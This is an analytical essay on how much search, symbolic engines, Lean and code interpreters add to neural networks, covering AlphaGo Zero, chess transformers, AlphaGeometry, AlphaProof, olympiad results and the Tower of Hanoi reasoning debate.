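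The key idea is that the search usually picks better moves than the network does, so its output can serve as training data. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, and the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. Dividing by 1,600 gives the targets π, which are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ

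where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Gradient descent shifts the network's probability from the first move towards the second. The next search then starts from a better guess and finds better moves still. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) treats this as a general recipe in which a fast network learns to reproduce the output of a slow program that contains it.

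After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated 3,055, while the full system, with five seconds per move, was rated 5,185. The raw network's rating is at least as interesting as the result Google DeepMind (2017) emphasised, an earlier AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the previously published version that had defeated a champion. Without looking ahead, the network was rated only 89 points below the many-machine system that had beaten Fan Hui. That suggests professional strength, though Silver and colleagues don't report any games between the raw network and a professional.

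Search during play added 2,130 Elo points to this network's rating. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, which is too rare to check in practice. The network's own 3,055 points also depend on search, because search supplied its training targets throughout. The other 2,130 depend on the network as well as on hand-written code, since the search works by running the network repeatedly. When Silver and colleagues kept the search and changed only the network's design, two changes added about 600 points each.

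A chess program from September 2026, described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, shows the same pattern. One network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to copy the first, reached 2,873 with the same number of searches. The original scored higher than that with a tenth as many, so ten times as much search didn't make up for the weaker network.

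### Chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go to work out each new position, whereas MuZero's search uses a learned model. One part of MuZero's network turns the board into an array of numbers, and another takes that array and a move and predicts the next array. A third part predicts move probabilities and a value from each array. Training adjusts the network so that the probabilities match the search results and the values match the outcome of the game. MuZero roughly matched AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. MuZero's programmers still wrote the tree search and supplied the list of legal moves in the actual position.

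In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed the search as well. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human chess games, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

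The tournament included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. "Policy only" means playing the move the network gives the highest probability, and "value only" means playing the move that leads to the position the network rates highest.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
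| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer came within about 410 points of the Stockfish setting that produced its training data. It can't have done this by memorising, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the data. The line between playing with and without search can be blurred, though, because the value-only players try each move and rate the result, which is already a search one move deep.

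Ruoss and colleagues' transformer earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which they call grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs there. They suggest the gap arises because people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because ratings on such sites run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. I agree with them, and later measurements suggest a strong but not elite player. *CHSM8* (2026) rated three sizes of the transformer against Stockfish at 2,403 to 2,584, with the middle size ahead of the largest.

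The program also used some search in those games. Its only input is the current position, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next. When several moves all looked certain to win, it sometimes switched between them and failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by calling Stockfish whenever the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, the program played Stockfish's move. They also added a rule to avoid accidental draws by repetition.

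### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might have learned an enormous number of rules of thumb, or it might do some look-ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for look-ahead in Leela's policy network. In one of its puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

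Researchers changed a small detail of each puzzle so that the winning move no longer looked best, and recorded the network's internal activity. They then copied the activity for a single square into the network's processing of the original puzzle. Doing this for the destination of the player's second move lowered the odds of the right answer enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, copying the activity for the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37%.

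They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, a simple program could predict the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, mostly by discarding those that a weaker network could solve, and they used only puzzles that Leela got right. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and following one line of play is much more limited than a tree search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network processes positions up to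 seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but also that this varies greatly with the position.

A network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override what the lookahead finds. Miłosz and colleagues describe how the winning move often emerges in the middle layers before the last layer replaces it with a safer-looking one. A conventional search would have caught many of these mistakes by playing the moves out.

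### Stockfish and today's top engines

Stockfish began as a classical engine whose search and formula for judging positions were both written by hand. The search assumes that each side picks its best reply, and it skips moves that can't change the result. For example, if one move guarantees a draw and another lets the opponent win a queen for nothing, the search can usually skip the opponent's other replies to the second move.

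Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to judge positions. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. By version 16.1, the developers had removed the hand-written formula but kept the search. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, the program searches more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran about 4,000 simulations per second.

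Stockfish is the best evidence that learning hasn't made search unnecessary. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a public rating list from April 2026 that put Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. The Stockfish project claims that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18 and that the engine consistently wins championships. The championship claim is in tension with *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Leela beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments after a new network design added over 100 points. Whichever is stronger, both leading engines use search, and both have recently gained from better networks.

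Stockfish and Leela also use parts of each other's approach. Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. Stockfish, the classical engine, therefore now depends partly on a large network that learned from the output of a different search.

### Whether a network can internalise search

A network can learn much of what a search finds. The transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations plays far better than most people, and AlphaGo Zero's raw network nearly matched a system that had needed 176 graphics processors. But in every comparison above that tested the same network with and without search, search made it much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the remaining gap to Stockfish or whether that would take new ideas. In their smaller experiments, making the network deeper stopped helping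 at around 16 layers.

Internalising a search moves computation to training. Labelling the transformer's data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish running without parallel processing, and the resulting program is still too slow to do well in computer tournaments. So internalising a search doesn't necessarily save anything when the original is as efficient as Stockfish's. It can be worthwhile when the search has to run a large network many times. *CHSM8* reports that ChessLFM, another 2026 chess model, gains about 310 points from search but takes 30 times as long per move. Two of the *CHSM8* models, using one pass through the network per move, rated 50 to 70 points higher than ChessLFM with search.

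Such a network counts as free of search for someone running it, apart from exceptions like the calls to Stockfish in won positions, but not for someone asking whether neural networks need search to become this strong. Stockfish used search to produce all of the transformer's training labels, so the transformer can't be evidence that this search was unnecessary.

Better evidence would come from a network that never used search, in training or in play. AlphaGo's self-trained policy network came close in 2016. It used no search except a ladder routine, and it beat a program of strong amateur level. But it had first learned from the games of human experts, who look ahead. Miłosz and colleagues recently trained Leela's network further through self-play without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In nearly all the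 newly solved puzzles, the original network had already ranked the winning move second or third. None were puzzles in which that move's probability had been below about 5%. The run lasted only about 2,000 steps and began with a network that had learned from search, so it doesn't settle how far a network could get without search.

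## How much of mathematical ability comes from formal tools

The contribution of formal tools in mathematics is harder to isolate than that of search in games, where a network can still produce a legal move with the search switched off. This is because a formal program can do three jobs. It can help find a proof by deriving facts or testing possible steps, supply a training signal by showing a network which attempts succeeded, and check a finished proof. A language model that uses no formal tools during an exam may still have gained some of its skill from training with them, and a Lean proof of a new theorem doesn't show that Lean helped find it.

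### AlphaGeometry's loop

Symbolic programs found proofs long before language models existed. In 1996, for example, the prover EQP settled a question about Robbins algebras that had been open since the 1930s (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). Geometry programs are even older, but they struggled with auxiliary constructions, the extra points and lines that a proof needs but the problem doesn't mention.

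AlphaGeometry uses a language model to propose new points when its deduction engine can't finish a proof. The engine applies its rules to the known facts until it reaches the goal or can derive nothing new. Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can't derive enough facts to reach the goal, so the language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine resumes. BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems the loop repeats, and one olympiad solution needed three extra points.

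The engine also produced the training data. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generated almost a billion random sets of premises and had the engine derive what it could from them. It then traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of an auxiliary construction. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9% of them with auxiliary constructions, without using any human proofs.

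Their test set contained 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs).

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules plus algebra) | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
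| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems on its own, and adding the trained language model raised the total to 25. The model didn't have to be very precise, because the search kept up to 512 candidate constructions at a time. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when the search kept only 8 candidates.

### Geometry without the language model

Later work casts doubt on the table's apparent evidence that learning where to put a point helps solve 11 more problems, or at least 7 more than hand-written heuristics do.

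*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) revisited an algebraic technique from the 1970s. Wu's method turns a diagram into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks whether the conclusion follows from them, so it doesn't need extra points added to the diagram. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software couldn't express 4 of the 30. Running it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine solved 21 on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had failed, so Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

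In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) solved 25 problems without the neural network by adding points at random. By their count, AlphaGeometry had solved only 24, because one of its published proofs relies on the unjustified assumption that three points lie on a line. Their full method, HAGeo, solved 28 by prioritizing points with notable properties, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle.

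The 30 problems are fairly easy by olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues also assembled a set of 409. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of these, random points solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263, or 287 with four times as many attempts. But AlphaGeometry differed from the other two in more than how it chose points. HAGeo's engine, which was also used with random points, is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two differently named points that turn out to be the same. AlphaGeometry also ran with a much narrower search than in its original tests. Because random points and HAGeo shared an engine, the difference between their scores shows that choosing points well matters, though hand-written rules can do it.

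In olympiad geometry, most of the problem-solving ability came from the symbolic engine. The language model's good guesses were valuable when each guess was slow to test, but a faster engine could make up for worse guesses. AlphaGeometry is therefore good evidence for symbolic methods in geometry, but weak evidence that geometry needs both a language model and a symbolic engine. These results may not reveal much about the hardest problems, since even HAGeo solved only 2 of the 22 in the top difficulty band.

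*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGeometry solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. The new system has a stronger language model and a symbolic engine over 300 times faster, which sped up both training data generation and proof search. Its formal language was also extended to cover 88% of the problems, up from 66%. The old version solved about 82% of the problems it could express and the new one about 95%, so much of the improvement came from being able to express more of the problems.

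According to The Decoder, AlphaGeometry2's language models could write full proofs as well as suggest points. This suggested that similar systems might work without a symbolic engine.

### AlphaProof and learning from Lean

In most areas of mathematics, no engine can derive everything relevant in a few seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works in Lean, where a "proof state" lists what is known and what remains to be proved, and a "tactic" is a short command that changes the proof state. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't work. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes P and Q, and another splits the goal into proving Q and proving P.

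In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat theorem proving as a single-player game. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. When a goal splits into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts, so if one part takes three tactics and the other five, the score is −5, not −8. This encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

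A network with 3 billion parameters reads the proof state, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Its suggestions guide a tree search much like AlphaGo Zero's, except that Lean computes the result of each tactic. The search converts an estimate of n remaining steps into a value of γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is below 1. If γ were 0.9, a state one step from the end would have a value of 1, and a state five steps away would have a value of 0.66.

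AlphaProof learned in several stages:

1. The network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written Lean proofs.
2. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements, often making several translations of the same problem.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network trained on the attempts that Lean accepted.

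Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it.

When an ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on variants of it, in the same way as before. Gemini and other software generate hundreds of thousands of these variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Hubert and colleagues report the results for different amounts of computation on Google's TPU chips. The IMO column covers past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

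| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Extending the search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, added about 11 points to each score. Training on variants added about 15 more but required much more compute.

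Lean has a different role here from AlphaGeometry's engine, because it carries out the network's suggested steps and rejects invalid ones but doesn't work out a strategy. Its largest contribution was probably to training. The network first learned to imitate human Lean proofs, then became far stronger through reinforcement learning, with feedback that came entirely from Lean. It also came to need less search because, as in Go, it had learned some of what the search used to find. The final version solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 simulations, which early versions couldn't match even with vastly more.

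### The 2024 olympiad

An IMO paper has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry2 a fourth, for 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the solutions by the official rules and gave all four full marks.

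The conditions differed from a contestant's. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and they could not translate one combinatorics problem during the first day. AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. Some problems, such as finding all functions with a given property, also required an answer before the proof. For each of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, produced 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

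Translating the problems by hand probably mattered less than it might seem, since in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly formalised all three problems that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, however, and the automatic translator also did worst in combinatorics, with a success rate of 33% on a test set of past problems, compared with 81% in algebra. The effect of the extra time is harder to rule out.

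### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, two general language models each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. Liu notes that the IMO certified the result of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, whereas former medallists graded OpenAI's experimental model. Both models wrote their proofs in natural language, and The Decoder reported that they used no symbolic tools while solving the problems.

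Lean-based systems also improved in 2025, so natural-language systems had not made formal ones obsolete. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalised high-school competition problems, where the best result before the 2024 olympiad was about 43%. But it proved only 5.3% of the Putnam problems in Hubert and colleagues' comparison, while AlphaProof proved 56.1%. Liu also lists Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle among the increasingly strong Lean provers of this period.

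For the 2026 olympiad, the best-documented official result is NVIDIA's. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes the company's entry, a system built on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model that used no formal prover, external tools or internet access. Official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

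Nemotron's method is still a search with a verifier, but the verifier is a language model instead of Lean. Three versions of the model first write 384 attempts at each problem. Two versions then judge every attempt eight times each, and the system accepts a proof only if they judge it complete and correct all 16 times. Otherwise, it sends the best attempts back for revision with the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. Language models also supplied the example proofs and did the judging when NVIDIA trained the two specialist versions.

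These judges were fairly reliable, but their total of about 32 points was too high because they scored the proofs of Problems 3 and 6 too generously. A separate panel of language models made the same mistake, which suggests a systematic error that extra votes wouldn't fix.

The other 2026 scores are unofficial and come from developers and graders they chose. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) ran five models on the six problems using different harnesses. A second language model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Each proof received either seven points or none, which gives some protection against generous partial credit. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in its maker's coding agent and in AutoFyn's harness. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn's harness. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that does use Lean, with a final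 judge that compares the formal proof with the informal one and rejects the solution if part of the argument is missing. A former medallist and OpenAI's Codex graded its proofs separately.

### Research results in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Lampinen discusses, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant can be undone. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, which means it preserves small areas, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it. According to Liu, the counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three dimensions that sends different points to the same place. It settles the question in three or more dimensions,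 but the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

Other people verified the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day, and Terence Tao published an explanation. Formal software wasn't essential for checking it, since anyone with an ordinary algebra program could compute the determinant and confirm that two points map to the same place. How the model found the map is less clear. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes Tao's remark that the construction was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". That is evidence against a blind computer search, but the language model could still have used algebra software to test its ideas.

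OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 is harder to assess. An unreleased model produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of results. Many came with Lean proofs, but Liu reports that about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also says that OSVerify, a checking system Liu helped build, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OSVerify uses language models rather than Lean, so those findings need independent confirmation.

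A Lean proof is strong evidence that a formal statement is true, provided the statement means what its author intended, but it doesn't show how the proof was found. The model may have tested its ideas in Lean throughout, or it may have written an ordinary proof that another program translated afterwards. The second happened in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by Paul Erdős and the program Aristotle formalised them. The language model found the arguments and the formal system checked them, although some of the problems already had published solutions.

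Some research results have relied on people to check them instead. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May, nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Such checking gets harder as proofs get longer. Liu reports that in November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and released mainly as about 17 million lines of Lean. A claim this important needs much more confirmation, but nobody could referee that much code by reading it. If mathematicians come to accept the proof, they will be relying heavily on Lean's checker.

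The main systems compare as follows.

| System | Formal tools in finding the proof | Formal tools in training | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Engine made every deduction | Engine generated all the examples | Engine, later people |
| AlphaProof | Lean ran every step | Lean accepted or rejected attempts | Lean, then two mathematicians |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | None reported | Possibly | IMO |
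| Nemotron, 2026 | None | None described in its olympiad training | Language models, then IMO graders |
| Jacobian counterexample | Unclear | Unclear | Isabelle and mathematicians |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Unclear | Unclear | Lean for many of them |

### Whether removing Lean improved performance

Lampinen claims that performance improved when Google DeepMind removed the formal structure, based on the company's scores of 28 points in 2024 and 35 points in 2025. The scores are right, but they can't show that removing the structure caused the improvement. When the company stopped using Lean, it also replaced AlphaProof with a different model, which had different training data, used computation differently and worked on a different set of problems. AlphaProof's network had only 3 billion parameters, while Nemotron, for comparison, has 550 billion.

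Removing the formal part from the earlier systems would almost certainly have made them worse. GPT-4 solved none of the 30 geometry problems when it wrote whole proofs on its own. As late as 2025, Hubert and colleagues cited recent studies in which language models did poorly on olympiad proofs. Most likely, language models improved until they could work without Lean, rather than having been held back by it all along.

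Lampinen is right about one drawback of formal structure, which is that a system can't work on a problem it can't express. Lean's library lacked much of the geometry that olympiad problems use, so AlphaProof had to leave those problems to another system. Even experts found the combinatorics problems hard to translate. AlphaGeometry2 improved a lot just from having a richer formal language. A model that reasons in English avoids this obstacle, which could account for some of the improvement in 2025.

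The olympiad results also show only which tools a model used while solving problems. The Decoder notes that verifiers may have helped train the 2025 systems, and Marra and colleagues count theorem provers and proof checkers among the sources of supervision for current frontier models. Nemotron is better evidence for Lampinen's view, because language models did the judging both in its olympiad training and in the contest. But its olympiad training started from an existing model and used example proofs from another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and either model could have learned from formal proofs earlier.

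Olympiad results show that a language model can reach gold-medal level without using formal tools during the exam. To find out whether formal tools help, one would have to train two copies of the same model with equal computation, one on feedback from Lean and the other on feedback from language-model judges, and then test both with and without Lean.

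## What code, solvers and planners add to language models

Outside formal mathematics, much of the symbolic help that language models get comes from ordinary code. The effect of a code interpreter is easy to test because the same model can answer the same question with and without it. If the score rises with the interpreter, it may be carrying out steps that the model would get wrong, it may be letting the system make many attempts and discard the failures, or the designer may have built in knowledge that the model lacked.

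### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the sum of the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000.

1. The harness gives the model the question and a description of the available tools, including a Python interpreter.
2. The model writes a request that names the interpreter and contains a short program, such as `print(sum(n*n for n in range(1, 1001)))`.
3. The harness recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the program.
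4. The harness adds the output, 333833500, to the model's input text.
5. The model continues from there, either answering the user or requesting another run.

The interpreter receives the program but not the question. If the model had written 1000 instead of 1001, Python would have left out the last number and returned 332833500 without warning.

A tool can help a model just by finding relevant text, without calculating anything. *To Infinity and Beyond*, a 2025 paper on tool use, gave recurrent networks a command that lists every place where a pattern occurs in their input. The networks used the results to solve problems about graphs with 1,000 nodes, larger than any they had trained on.

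### When a program is in charge

In a tool call, the model decides when to run the program and what to do with the result. Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed a different arrangement in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argue that language models can't plan by themselves but are useful for suggesting plans. In their design, the model proposes a plan and external programs, called critics, check it. If a critic finds a fault, the model gets the criticism and tries again.

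For example, a model might propose that a one-armed robot pick up a parcel and then unlock a door. A critic that tracks what the robot is holding would reject this, because the robot has no free hand for the key. The model might then propose unlocking the door first.

If the critics describe the world correctly, any plan they accept will work. But the model may never propose such a plan, and someone has to write the critics. People sometimes do the critics' job without noticing. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) points out that in some apparent demonstrations of planning, a person kept prompting the model until it produced an acceptable plan.

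ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles created by Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle. His software ran them on the example grids and kept the ones that gave the right output. This method solved about half of the public test puzzles.

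If each program independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, 5,000 programs have a 99.3% chance of including at least one that is right. Identifying it requires testing the programs on the examples, but a program can fit all the examples and still apply the wrong rule to the new grid.

Experiments can separate the possible reasons for a gain. If the gain comes from exact execution, it should disappear when the model has to execute its program itself. If it comes from filtering, a system without the tool should catch up when given the same number of attempts and the same check. If it comes from the designer's knowledge, it should shrink on tasks the designer didn't prepare for. Researchers have run the first test on the Tower of Hanoi.

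### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used this puzzle and three others to test "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 received the rules and had to produce a complete list of moves without tools. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

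Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to almost zero with more. Near that point they started writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes how a small model, Qwen3-4B, failed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first illegal move was move 23, when it tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made more illegal moves and announced after 63 moves that it had finished, although the puzzle needs at least 127.

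Marcus called Apple's paper a knockout blow for language models. He concluded that they are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms".

### What the critics got right

Some of the larger puzzles were too long to be a fair test. A puzzle with 20 disks takes more than a million moves, far more than a model could write in 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped all sizes above 12 disks and replied that the models went wrong long before they ran out of tokens. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

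A sudden collapse also doesn't prove that a model lacks a general method, because small errors can compound. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model's chance of completing L moves as pᴸ, where p is its probability of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
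|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Utsho and colleagues expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles got harder, and took an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. Their own formula undermines this test, because someone who knows the algorithm perfectly but slips on 1% of moves would show much the same collapse. But occasional slips wouldn't make the chains of thought shorter. Claude also failed within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle after making more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, which is harder to explain if errors occur at a constant rate.

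The clearest mistake was in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes, some of the versions given to the models had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the versions with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the models still perform poorly after the correction.

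Other critics objected to the ban on tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, called the problem an "agentic gap" and attributed the apparent limit on reasoning to the experiment's design. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in preliminary testing. Marcus dismisses a widely shared critique, apparently this one, as an AI-generated joke full of errors. But the experiment with programs was easy to repeat, and its main result held up.

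### Letting the models run code

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested four models on Apple's puzzles, with five attempts at each puzzle size. In one condition, the model wrote a program and Python ran it. In another, the model wrote a program and then worked through it itself. In a third, the model had a scratchpad where it could save its progress and continue in a new response. The results for DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi were as follows.

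| How the model solved the puzzle | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the moves directly | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrote a program and worked through it | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Used a scratchpad | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrote a program for Python to run | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The other three models also solved every size when Python ran the program, and none solved nine or more disks in any other condition. The models could write the right program but couldn't carry it out for long enough themselves, which shows the value of exact execution. Output length can't explain the failure at nine disks. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 511 moves would take about 5,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 could write 64,000.

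Shojaee and colleagues argue that standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing a program that solves them shows little about reasoning. That is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, a common exercise for beginning programmers. But it doesn't help someone choosing a system to use, because they have no reason to take the interpreter away.

The benefit of Python varied a lot between puzzles and models. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and Checker Jumping involves swapping two rows of checkers. DeepSeek-V3 is the version without a long chain of thought.

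| Puzzle | V3 alone | V3 with Python | R1 alone | R1 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blocks World, 3 blocks | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 checkers per colour | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

DeepSeek-V3 did worse on small Blocks World puzzles with Python than without it, presumably because it could move three blocks more reliably than it could write a general program for moving blocks. With Python, each model's score was the same at every puzzle size. A correct program works at any size, so the difficulty had shifted from carrying out the steps to writing the program.

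Checker Jumping shows this even more clearly. With three checkers of each colour, the puzzle has only 140 possible arrangements, and a correct search program would examine them all almost instantly. Since every attempt failed, the problem must lie in the programs the models wrote, or in how the experiment ran or scored them.

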